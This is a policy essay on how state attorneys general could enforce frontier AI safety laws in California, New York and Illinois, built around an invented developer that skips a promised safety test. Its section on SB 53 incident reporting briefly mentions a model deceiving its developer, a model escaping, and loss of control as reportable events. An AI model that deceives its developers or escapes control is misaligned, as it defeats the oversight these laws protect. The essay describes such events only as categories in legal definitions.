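Tarnhill's auditor would have to record both the missing test and the company's claim that its own tests were equivalent. The attorney general would then have a specialist's account of the violation without having to employ a specialist. This largely answers the complaint that an attorney general hears about violations only by accident.

The audit has gaps, though. The auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, so a company that promised little can pass easily. The audit doesn't cover incident reporting, which falls under a different section of the act. The attorney general has a right only to the redacted report and would need a subpoena to see the rest.

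Nobody supervises the auditors either. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, who will usually hope to be hired again. Financial auditing had the same weakness until the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Under SB 1047, the Government Operations Agency would have written binding rules for AI auditors, with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models, and the attorney general could have sought penalties from an auditor who knowingly misrepresented the facts. SB 315 instead requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist for frontier AI. If Illinois revived some version of the Board of Frontier Models, its most useful job would be to set those standards.

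### The example of the transportation board

The US National Transportation Safety Board is the best evidence that an expert body can achieve a lot without the power to punish. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and many serious accidents on railways, roads and water. It has five members and a staff of about 400. It can subpoena evidence and take charge of the wreckage, but it cannot fine a company, ground an aircraft or write a regulation. To get changes made, it can only publish its findings and recommendations.

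Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, partly because investigators sometimes have to criticise the department's regulators. It also barred lawyers from using the board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits. Manufacturers and airlines lend their engineers to the board's investigations, and they would be less willing to do so if the findings led directly to a penalty.

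Since 1967 the board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations, and by its own count recipients have adopted roughly four in five. In 1983 a fire on an Air Canada jet killed 23 people. The board called for better fire protection in cabins. Within two years the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, had ordered smoke detectors in lavatories, fire-resistant seats and emergency lighting near the floor.

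That success depended on a regulator that could turn advice into an order. The law also requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond within 90 days to each recommendation the board makes to the department, and to give reasons for rejecting any. The board's recommendations have had much less effect where the recipient was unwilling or nobody had the power to act. After a 1969 accident in Connecticut, the board called for automatic systems to prevent train collisions. Congress made them compulsory only in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them at the end of 2020. In 2013 the board recommended that every state lower its blood alcohol limit for drivers to 0.05%, but a decade later only Utah had done so.

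Expert advice on AI in California would be in much the same position as the advice on drink-driving. The Department of Technology and the Office of Emergency Services can recommend changes to SB 53, but only the legislature can make them. An attorney general cannot turn a recommendation into a rule, and can sue only over conduct that the law already forbids. SB 1047 was slightly better in this respect, because the Government Operations Agency could have put expert advice into its guidance.

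The Board of Frontier Models would also have lacked the transportation board's investigative powers. Such powers matter even more for AI than for aviation, because a skipped test is much harder to notice than a plane crash. A stronger board would have had access to incident reports and unredacted protocols, and the Government Operations Agency would have had to answer its recommendations in writing by a set deadline. Neither change would have required a new licensing power or a large staff.

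### Staff, priorities and elections

The most obvious weakness of an attorney general is a lack of technical staff. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, expected to spend $2 million a year on outside consultants and eight posts for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. None of those posts is clearly meant for someone who can evaluate a frontier model. The enacted law probably costs the department less, because it moved the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services.

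A separate bill would have required the department to build its own AI expertise. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025) puts the cost at $7 million a year for 28 posts and outside consultants. In both cases, the department said it could not do the work without new money.

These are small sums for a state the size of California, and much less than a new regulator would cost. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the legislature on the budget, estimated that a commission to oversee frontier AI companies, proposed as a ballot measure, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees and penalties. An attorney general can also hire experts for a particular case. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general recover legal fees and costs from a company that lost, and would have put the penalties into a fund for further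 enforcement. Illinois also sends penalties to a fund for its attorney general. The maximum penalty there is $1 million for a first violation, so one successful case could bring in half of what California's department expected to spend in a year.

But hired experts start work only after someone has decided to open a case. The office still needs a few people on staff who can read a company's framework and notice that a promised evaluation is missing. A legislature that relies on the attorney general should fund them in the same bill.

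Even with more money, other work would compete for the office's attention. California planned to have its Consumer Protection Section enforce SB 53, and according to a California Legislature (2025) fiscal analysis, the same section would have enforced a bill on AI products for children. As with SB 53, the existing budget had no room for the work. The governor vetoed the children's bill, but legislators were considering many others on AI that year, some of which public prosecutors would have enforced. Parents complain to the state about chatbots that harm their children, but when a company skips a safety test, nobody outside it may know. An office that responds to complaints will therefore tend to neglect the violations that frontier AI laws are meant to catch. Illinois's audits help because they give the attorney general a document every year, whether or not anyone has complained.

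Elections may distort the choice of cases further. Voters elect the attorney general in California, New York and Illinois, and many attorneys general go on to run for governor. A lawsuit against a famous company after a disaster is good publicity, unlike a dispute over the wording of a risk assessment. In California, such a dispute may also upset an industry that is one of the state's biggest sources of tax revenue. The industry can also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and named all three states among its first targets.

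Appointed regulators also face political pressure, though it is less visible. Voters can remove an attorney general who ignores a serious violation, but not a board member. The greater danger is that if the attorney general declines to sue over the main safety duties, no private citizen or city can sue instead. The main protection is that several states have similar laws. A model released nationally is subject to all of them, so a company would avoid enforcement only if three attorneys general declined to sue.

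### Several states and one Congress

Companies see the same fact as a burden. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. Tarnhill could indeed face three lawsuits over one skipped test, before judges who might disagree about what it had promised in its framework.

The state laws are more alike than the word "patchwork" implies. Illinois used the same core template as California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and it barred its cities and counties from adding rules for frontier models. A company can publish one framework for all three states. The laws differ mostly in procedure, such as the deadline for reporting an incident and whether an audit is required. Attorneys general often investigate large companies jointly, as they did with tobacco, and a joint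 case would avoid most of the duplication.

Congress could remove the differences by overriding state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. It has considered doing so several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force in the federal Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override many of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal move of this kind since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law. An executive order cannot do so by itself, but a court could still strike down a state law, and Congress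 has broad power to displace state rules on interstate commerce.

The most substantial bipartisan proposal of 2026 came in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 a month later, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, according to Capitol News Illinois.

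By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general override of the state laws, and they still stood. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard with tougher oversight. Illinois has prepared for a federal standard by letting its emergency agency accept compliance with federal rules in place of the state's own, but only if the federal rules include equivalent incident reporting and independent audits.

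Federal pre-emption would probably weaken an attorney general less than a specialised state regulator. If Congress overrode only the laws aimed at AI developers, New York's new office would lose most of its work, while attorneys general could still sue AI companies under general laws against fraud and unfair business practices. However, state law would no longer require companies to publish safety frameworks, and it is much harder to accuse a company of breaking its word if it has promised nothing in writing.

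## The case for waiting until harm is done or imminent

Tarnhill, the invented company, skipped a safety test it had promised, but this hurt nobody. Several critics of SB 1047 thought the state should not penalise a company until its violation had caused harm or was about to. Acting sooner is usually called "pre-harm enforcement". In August 2024 the California Legislature partly agreed with the critics.

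### What the critics wanted

Anthropic made the most detailed case for waiting in its July 2024 letter to the State Assembly's appropriations committee. The draft at the time let the state seek large penalties if a developer's safety protocol did not provide "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic accepted that this might suit a mature industry, but argued that the best practices in AI safety were still a matter of original research, so the state could easily demand the wrong ones.

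Anthropic's main evidence was its own experience. Its leaders had spent months writing a similar voluntary protocol, and they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. An agency that had never built a frontier model would presumably have had more trouble.

Anthropic proposed what it called deterrence instead. Each developer would have to write and publish a protocol, but the state would have no say in its contents. If shortcomings in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if a criminal had misused the model. Courts don't blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the maker could not realistically have prevented it. Anthropic argued that an AI developer often can prevent such misuse by training the model to refuse.

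A developer that expects to pay for disasters has a reason to look for whatever prevents them, and it knows its models better than any official does. If it is penalized for breaking rules instead, it has a reason to follow them even if they don't help.

Other critics worried more about unpredictability, since a company could make a sensible decision and find a year later that an official disagreed. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible, requirements" backed by harsh penalties, according to the June 2024 analysis for the California State Assembly. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told the bill's author that it would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. But the Chamber also objected to liability for failing to foresee harmful uses of a model, which is roughly what Anthropic wanted in place of pre-harm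 enforcement.

Waiting for harm does not protect sensible decisions very well either. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told others that a flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent not to pay. Three-quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost, but most of the second group thought the city had been negligent. Jurors judging a developer after a disaster would be in the second group's position.

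Anthropic would still have let the state act before harm if a developer failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent and catastrophic risk to public safety. Tarnhill did not implement its protocol and then made a false statement about it, so even Anthropic, the most prominent critic of pre-harm enforcement, would have let the state penalise Tarnhill.

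### The clause in the final bill

The California Legislature went further than Anthropic had asked. Under the final text of SB 1047, the attorney general could seek the main civil penalty only for a violation that "causes death or bodily harm to another human", harms property, causes its theft or misappropriation, or "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety". A developer could no longer face that penalty just for failing to publish or follow a protocol.

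The required harm is small, since one injured person or any amount of damaged property would be enough. The bill used a separate term, "critical harm", for the large disasters that developers had to guard against. The short summary in thezvi, *Guide to SB 1047*, a blogger's reading of the whole bill, makes critical harm a condition of the penalty, which is a stricter condition than the bill's text sets.

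Causation would have been much harder to prove, because the violation itself, and not just the model, had to have caused the harm. If a company had skipped a test, the attorney general would have had to show that the test would have revealed the weakness and that the company would then have fixed it or delayed the release. The company would have held most of the evidence on both points.

The bill did not define "imminent", and it is unclear whether the word applies to "threat" as well as to "risk". If it applies only to "risk", any threat to public safety would have been enough, and the clause would have protected developers much less than it seems to. A court would probably have applied it to both, since Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, explained the change as a response to worries about "premature enforcement". Anthropic had wanted the risk to be catastrophic as well as imminent,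 but the legislature left out "catastrophic", so a danger to a handful of people might have qualified.

The attorney general would have had to prove the violation, the harm or imminent risk, and the connection between them, rather than the developer having to prove that its model was safe.

The limit applied only to those penalties. The same section listed injunctions separately, without mentioning harm, so the attorney general could have sought one against Tarnhill at once. Anthropic noticed this, and its August letter to the governor called the injunction power "a vector for overreach", although much narrower than what the bill had contained before.

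The penalties for auditors, for operators of large computing clusters and for retaliation against whistleblowers did not depend on harm either. Oddly, an auditor who knowingly misdescribed Tarnhill's tests could have owed a penalty at once, but if Tarnhill had deceived an honest auditor, it would have owed none under the act until somebody was hurt or about to be.

Before August, nearly the same condition applied to injunctions instead of civil penalties. The California Legislature's digest of the June 2024 version described a civil penalty for violating the act and mentioned no need for harm. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), a court could order a developer to modify, fully shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The August amendments moved nearly the same words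 from the clause on injunctions to the clause on penalties. This made it harder for the state to collect money before any harm and, at least on paper, easier to obtain an order, though judges have their own strict tests for granting one.

### Tarnhill's luck changes

Three versions of the Tarnhill story show how much these details matter. In all three, the computing power for Tarnhill's model cost more than $100 million, so SB 1047 would have applied.

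In the first version, nothing happens after the release. In the second, a criminal gang uses the model six weeks later to break into the control system of a town's water supply, and an engineer disconnects the system minutes before the gang can change the chemical dosing. In the third, nobody notices the break-in in time, thirty people become seriously ill, and the damage comes to $40 million. The skipped test would have checked whether the model could help with this kind of break-in.

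| | SB 1047, July 2024 draft | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Penalty available; no order against the model | No penalty; court order possible | Penalty available |
| Near miss | Penalty available; order possible if the model poses an imminent risk | Penalty only if the violation counts as an imminent risk or threat; court order possible | Penalty available, for the same violations |
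| Realised harm | Penalty available; order possible | Penalty if the violation caused the harm; court order possible | Penalty available, for the same violations |

The near miss would have been the hardest case under the final text. The attorney general would argue that a whole town was in immediate danger for several minutes. Tarnhill would reply that the gang created that danger, and that skipping a test six weeks earlier had created only a general risk. The danger would be long past by the time of the trial, and the bill did not specify the moment at which a court should judge imminence. Neither I nor Tarnhill's lawyers could say which side would win.

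In the third version, the 30 illnesses are far short of mass casualties but would have been enough for a penalty. The dispute would then have been about causation, with Tarnhill insisting that its internal tests were just as likely to have caught the problem.

Under SB 53 the outcome makes little difference. Tarnhill violated its framework and misdescribed its testing in all three versions, and the attorney general can sue over both. The size of the penalty depends on "the severity of the violation", which may or may not include its consequences. The law has no penalty for the harm itself. If Tarnhill had promised no outside test, kept its weak promises and described them honestly, it would owe no penalty under SB 53, even in the third version, and the victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

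### What SB 53 penalises without an injury

The penalty clause of SB 53, in Public.Law's copy, covers the same four failures by a large developer as New York's: missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. None of them requires an injury. The list is close to the first two exceptions in Anthropic's July 2024 letter, so Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 a year later is not surprising. Anthropic praised the bill's disclosure requirements and contrasted them with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

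Late amendments to SB 53 reintroduced a harm requirement by narrowing some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually result in harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model now count only if death or bodily injury results. A model's deception of its developer is the only event that still qualifies without anyone being harmed.

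If a foreign intelligence service copied Tarnhill's weights, SB 53 would not require a report until somebody died or was injured, and by then nobody could get the weights back. A breach like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, which injured nobody, would probably have to be reported only if the model had also deceived its developer. It is doubtful that even the third version of the Tarnhill story would qualify, because no one lost control of the model and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

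The narrowing also weakens the rule that developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours to an imminent risk of death or serious injury, because that rule applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses the risk. In most cases, then, a developer does not have to give the warning until someone has already been hurt.

This is the hardest part of SB 53 to defend. The critics argued against penalising disputed technical choices before harm was done or imminent. But a developer does not need settled science to know that someone has stolen its weights, and a short report takes little effort. Officials who are supposed to act when harm is imminent also need to hear about events that nearly caused it.

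SB 1047's definition was better. It covered the theft or escape of weights, or a critical failure of controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Tarnhill would probably have had to report the near miss within 72 hours. But under the final text, a developer that failed to report would have owed no penalty unless that failure caused harm or created an imminent danger.

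### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability, which makes a company pay for harm it has caused, with regulation, which requires precautions whether or not harm occurs. He identified four factors that bear on the choice between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run. A penalty that depends on harm goes to the state instead of the victims, but it affects a company's incentives in much the same way as liability.

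Developers know more about their systems than the state does, which favours waiting, for the reason Anthropic gave. A rule based on poor information may demand too much of one company and too little of another. However, even developers cannot reliably estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

Companies' limited ability to pay is a strong argument against waiting. Suppose a $20 million test would halve the chance of a $100 billion disaster, from 0.1% to 0.05%. The test is worth doing because it prevents $50 million in expected harm. But suppose Tarnhill is worth $10 billion and cannot lose more than that. If it must pay for any disaster it causes, however careful it was, the test saves it only 0.05% of $10 billion, or $5 million. A company that cares only about its own losses will skip the test.

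A precaution that lowers the probability of a harm *h* by *Δp* is worth *Δp × h* to society. A company with assets *y* that expects to be held liable with probability *q* gains only *Δp × q × min(h, y)* from it. The gap grows as the harm gets larger relative to the company's assets.

Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment proof", and Shavell analysed the resulting incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. The test would then save Tarnhill its whole expected bill of $10 million (0.1% of $10 billion), which is still less than the test costs. Tarnhill would have to be worth $20 billion for the test to pay for itself, compared with $40 billion if it were liable regardless of care.

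Some frontier developers are worth far more than $100 billion, so the threat of liability should deter them from causing a disaster of that size, but it would not be enough for the worst cases. US agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. By that measure, a pandemic that killed a million people would cost over $10 trillion, which no company could pay.

SB 1047 seems designed to address this problem. It would have required courts to look past a corporate structure and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged that structure to avoid liability unreasonably and it would have frustrated recovery. A developer could not have avoided liability simply by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with no money. The bill would also have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. Neither provision would have helped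 if the whole corporate group lacked the money to pay.

Waiting also has the drawback that a developer might escape a lawsuit. Someone who builds a biological weapon may use several models, erase the records and never be caught, so nobody can show which developer contributed. SB 1047 partly addressed this by requiring developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions, and the critical harms they led to, could be traced back to that model. SB 53 has no equivalent. If Tarnhill thought it had a 50% chance of escaping a lawsuit, the test in the example would be worth half as much to it.

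Waiting is cheaper to administer because the state investigates only when something goes wrong. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, modelled this advantage and concluded that investigations under a negligence rule should therefore be more detailed than routine inspections. The saving is large for motorists or small factories, but it matters much less for a handful of frontier developers, since the state could examine all of them every year for a tiny fraction of what they spend on training.

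Two factors favour waiting and two oppose it, but for the worst risks the two against waiting carry more weight. Shavell concluded in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that society should directly constrain significant hazards to health and the environment. Catastrophic AI risks are much more like those hazards than like a typical traffic accident.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. The regulator cannot tell exactly how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them. Liability is weakened because companies may escape suit or be unable to pay. When the two are combined, the standard can be lower than it would be without liability, because liability pushes the more dangerous companies to do more than the minimum.

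Applied to frontier AI, the model supports modest duties that the state enforces before harm, along with serious liability afterwards. SB 53 imposes the modest duties but leaves liability to existing law. Anthropic warned about this kind of gap in its August 2024 letter, arguing that if transparency were the only requirement, companies could declare very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

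### When harm cannot be undone

The main argument against waiting is that some harm is irreversible. A penalty cannot bring back people who have died, and a developer cannot recall a model once strangers have copies of its weights. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 quotes the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report says that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities jump suddenly, and might even make it impossible to reduce the risk.

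Defenders of waiting can answer that the prospect of a penalty deters harm before it happens. Punishing murder doesn't revive the victim either, but it deters some murders. The same safety report also warns that early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary. A bad rule reduces safety too, if engineers spend their time complying with it instead of investigating the risks they consider most serious.

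Deterrence works only on a company that takes the risk seriously and expects to be able to pay. Anthropic presented honest sceptics' freedom not to guard against catastrophes they did not believe in as an advantage, "though they do so at their own peril". But if such a sceptic is wrong about a pandemic, nearly all the harm falls on other people. A duty enforced before harm occurs therefore matters most for these sceptical companies.

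SB 1047's provision on imminent harm would have helped only when danger built up visibly. A chemical plant may leak for days before it explodes, but an AI system could carry out a cyberattack in minutes, and a theft of model weights may create no identifiable danger until the thief uses them. In cases like these, the state has little or no time to act once harm is imminent.

Uncertainty about the science is a good reason not to fine a developer for choosing one kind of test over another, but not a good reason to excuse one that skipped a test it had promised or lied about the result. A court can decide whether either happened without knowing which tests work best. Companies can still avoid penalties by promising little, which is a reason to add minimum requirements as the science improves. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic suggested that more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little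 as two or three years, once best practices were better established. The two-year mark passed in August 2026.

### Near misses as a trigger

A legislature could also let the state act after a serious near miss. A court could then consider a real failure instead of relying on predictions alone, and nobody would have to be hurt first. SB 1047's definition of a safety incident would be a reasonable starting point. If a violation led to stolen weights, an escaped model or a critical failure of controls, and this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, the attorney general could seek a penalty without proving that the harm was imminent.

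Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a version of this for private lawsuits in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a small accident shows that a much larger one could have happened, courts would award punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. This directly addresses the judgment-proof problem, because the company pays for the risk of catastrophe while it still has money. If a weakness causes fifty $1 million accidents for every $100 billion disaster, adding $2 billion in damages to each small accident would make the company bear the full expected cost.

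American courts would be unlikely to allow punitive damages of $2 billion on top of $1 million in compensation, a ratio of 2,000 to 1. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. SB 1047 would not have removed this limit, since it tied punitive damages to California's existing rule, which requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A penalty set by statute would avoid the limit, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

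Penalising near misses could also encourage companies to hide them. Aviation has addressed this problem since 1976 with a confidential reporting system run by NASA. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but the protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. An AI law could similarly reduce the penalty for a developer that promptly reports a near miss, and raise it for one that conceals it. A company that promptly reported an honest mistake in testing would then face only a small penalty. Tarnhill would not qualify for the reduction, because it skipped its test on purpose to keep up with a competitor.

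## How large penalties must be to change behaviour

Tarnhill, the invented company, skipped its promised test because waiting five weeks for the laboratory would have cost it money. A penalty changes a decision like that only if the company expects to lose more by breaking its promise than by keeping it. The maximum penalties in California, New York and Illinois are almost certainly too small to do this. Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws allowed much larger penalties.

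### How the maximums fell

The final text of SB 1047, in AGORA's copy, capped a developer's penalty at 10% of the market price of the computing power that went into its model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. Because of the bill's $100 million cost threshold, the maximum for a first violation involving a newly trained model was always above $10 million, and it rose with the size of the model. In June 2024 the percentages were the same but applied to the whole cost of developing the model except labour, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

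New York started from the same idea. An early draft of the RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to 5% of total computing costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 instead set fixed maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025). Those sums are 10% and 30% of $100 million, the computing cost at which the act began to apply in the text published by the New York State Senate. The drafters may have applied SB 1047's percentages to the cheapest model covered. The switch to fixed sums lowered the maximum for a first violation from $50 million to $10 million for a model that cost $1 billion, but raised it for models that cost less than $200 million.

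The March 2026 amendments then divided both sums by ten. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Illinois adopted the same figures in SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins.

The California Assembly privacy committee's *SB 53* (September 2025) lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the concessions to the bill's opponents. According to the committee's earlier analysis, *SB 53* (July 2025), the $10 million maximum applied to only one kind of violation. The bill had several penalty tiers at that point, and the enacted clause, in Public.Law's copy, replaced them with a single maximum.

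| Violation by a large developer | July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

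Tarnhill knew it was breaking its promise. If a court had found that the missing test created no material risk, the July version would have allowed a penalty of $100,000 per violation. The enacted law allows $1 million. But California gave up the power to impose a larger penalty on a company that knowingly endangers people more than once.

The maximum fine in the EU is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million, which is close to the size at which the main American duties begin. Repeat offenders face the same maximum, although when setting a fine the Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted.

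### The reasons for the cuts

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still called SB 53's penalties "steep" after the September amendments. In a letter reprinted in the committee's September analysis, they objected that a company might owe $1 million for a paperwork error. They argued that this would punish developers acting in good faith without deterring real harm. They wanted the state to pursue only material failures and to give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty.

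The complaint about paperwork is partly justified, because the amendments that lowered the top penalty also removed the tier for minor mistakes. A judge can still set a small penalty for a late document, since the amount depends on severity, but the law gives no guidance on how small it should be, which the July tiers handled better.

A general right to correct violations would be a serious mistake, however. Tarnhill needed five weeks to complete its test. If it had been allowed 60 days after a warning to correct the violation, it could have released the model untested, run the test only once the attorney general noticed, and owed nothing. A grace period makes sense for a document that is a week late, but not for a safety step that is useful only if it comes before release.

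The governor who vetoed SB 1047 wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable." The committee called SB 53's penalty much more lenient than SB 1047's. Anthropic supported SB 53 anyway, but its reason points towards higher penalties. It wrote that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If so, a penalty would have to exceed the competitive advantage a company gains from those cuts to deter them.

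New York's stated reason for lowering its penalties was consistency. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the lower penalties as part of an alignment that could make it easier to comply in several states. Easier compliance is a good reason for states to share duties, deadlines and forms, but a poor reason for them to share penalties. A company that complies pays no penalties in either state, so different maximums don't add to its costs.

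### What it would take to deter Tarnhill

The standard way to work out how large a penalty must be comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose a company gains *g* by breaking a rule and has a probability *p* of having to pay a penalty *F*. On average, breaking the rule earns it *g − pF*. It does better by complying if that figure is negative, which means that

*p × F > g*, or *F > g / p*.

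Suppose an AI developer, Tarnhill, gains $50 million by releasing its model five weeks early and has a one-in-four chance of paying a penalty for it. The penalty must then exceed $200 million for its expected cost to be greater than the gain.

Both inputs are illustrative but plausible. Tarnhill's revenue is $2 billion a year, or about $190 million over the five-week delay, so a gain of $50 million is roughly a quarter of its revenue in that period. The chance of paying is about one in four if there is an even chance that anyone outside finds out, a 70% chance that the attorney general then sues, and a 70% chance that the state wins.

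Suppose the computing power for Tarnhill's model cost $1 billion, another illustrative figure. The table shows the most Tarnhill could owe for one violation under each scale, ignoring for now SB 1047's requirement of harm or imminent danger.

| Scale | Maximum | Average cost at a one-in-four chance | Chance of paying needed to outweigh $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53; first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | $250,000 | Not possible |
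| RAISE Act as passed in 2025, first violation | $10 million | $2.5 million | Not possible |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $60 million | $15 million | More than 83% |
| SB 1047, first violation (10%) | $100 million | $25 million | More than 50% |
| SB 1047, later violation (30%) | $300 million | $75 million | More than 17% |

On these assumptions, only the 30% penalty deters Tarnhill. The EU's maximum, which companies describe as severe, would deter it only if enforcement were nearly certain. A judge or the Commission would normally impose less than these maximums, and would do so years later, which reduces the cost to the company in today's money. At an interest rate of 10%, paying $200 million in three years is equivalent to paying about $150 million today.

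Better detection helps deter violations only if the maximum penalty is large enough. Illinois's annual audits might raise the chance that a company pays a penalty from a quarter to three-quarters. If the company gains $50 million from a violation, the penalty needed to deter it would then fall from $200 million to about $67 million. But if the maximum penalty is $1 million, even certain punishment leaves the company $49 million better off.

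SB 1047's penalty is a much weaker deterrent once its harm requirement is taken into account. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the skipped test leads to harm or imminent danger, and, if it does, a 50% chance that the state can prove the connection. Tarnhill then has a 0.5% chance of paying $100 million, an average cost of $500,000. Under SB 53 it has a 25% chance of paying $2 million for the skipped test and the false statement about it, which also averages $500,000. With these numbers, the tougher-looking bill would have deterred Tarnhill no better than the law that replaced it. SB 1047 also allowed damages, but those would mostly have depended on harm as well.

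For the biggest developers, the American maximums are even smaller relative to revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, a $1 million penalty equals about eight minutes' revenue, and a $100 million penalty equals about 13 hours' revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, but at any plausible profit margin, eight minutes' revenue would be too little to affect a decision about when to release a model.

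A small penalty may even do harm by making a violation look like something a company can buy. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for lateness. The number of late parents at those centres nearly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. AI companies may respond differently from parents, since they have lawyers to remind them that a violation is illegal. But a company that already sees safety rules as a cost of doing business can easily budget for a $1 million penalty.

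### How many violations?

All of these calculations depend on what counts as one violation, because SB 53 sets its maximum "per violation" and does not define the term. Tarnhill violated its framework once and made one false statement about it, so the obvious maximum is $2 million. But if it repeated the false statement in a blog post and in letters to 40 corporate customers, the attorney general could argue that it made 42 false statements and violated its framework once, for a maximum of $43 million.

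The New York and Illinois laws are also ambiguous about when their $3 million maximum applies. It covers a "subsequent" violation, which could mean any violation after the first in the same lawsuit, or only one that follows an earlier judgment. On the first reading, Tarnhill's 43 violations could cost it $127 million in each of these two states. If all three states sued and won, the total would be almost $300 million, and a one-in-four chance of paying that would be enough to deter it. On the second reading, New York and Illinois could each get no more than $43 million.

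Courts have accepted very large violation counts in consumer cases, though few judges would treat 40 copies of a sentence as 40 separate wrongs deserving the full penalty. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The judge counted about 275,000 violations and set the penalty at $1,250 for each. In 2022 an appeals court reduced the total to $302 million. California is now seeking up to $2,500 per violation from OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, one of the laws used in the Johnson & Johnson case.

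Consumer statutes can produce totals like that because a company that deceives many customers can be penalised for many violations. The frontier AI laws mostly punish failures that happen once per model or per document, however many people use the model. A maximum of $2,500 per violation under a consumer statute can therefore lead to a larger total penalty than a maximum of $1 million per violation under a frontier AI law.

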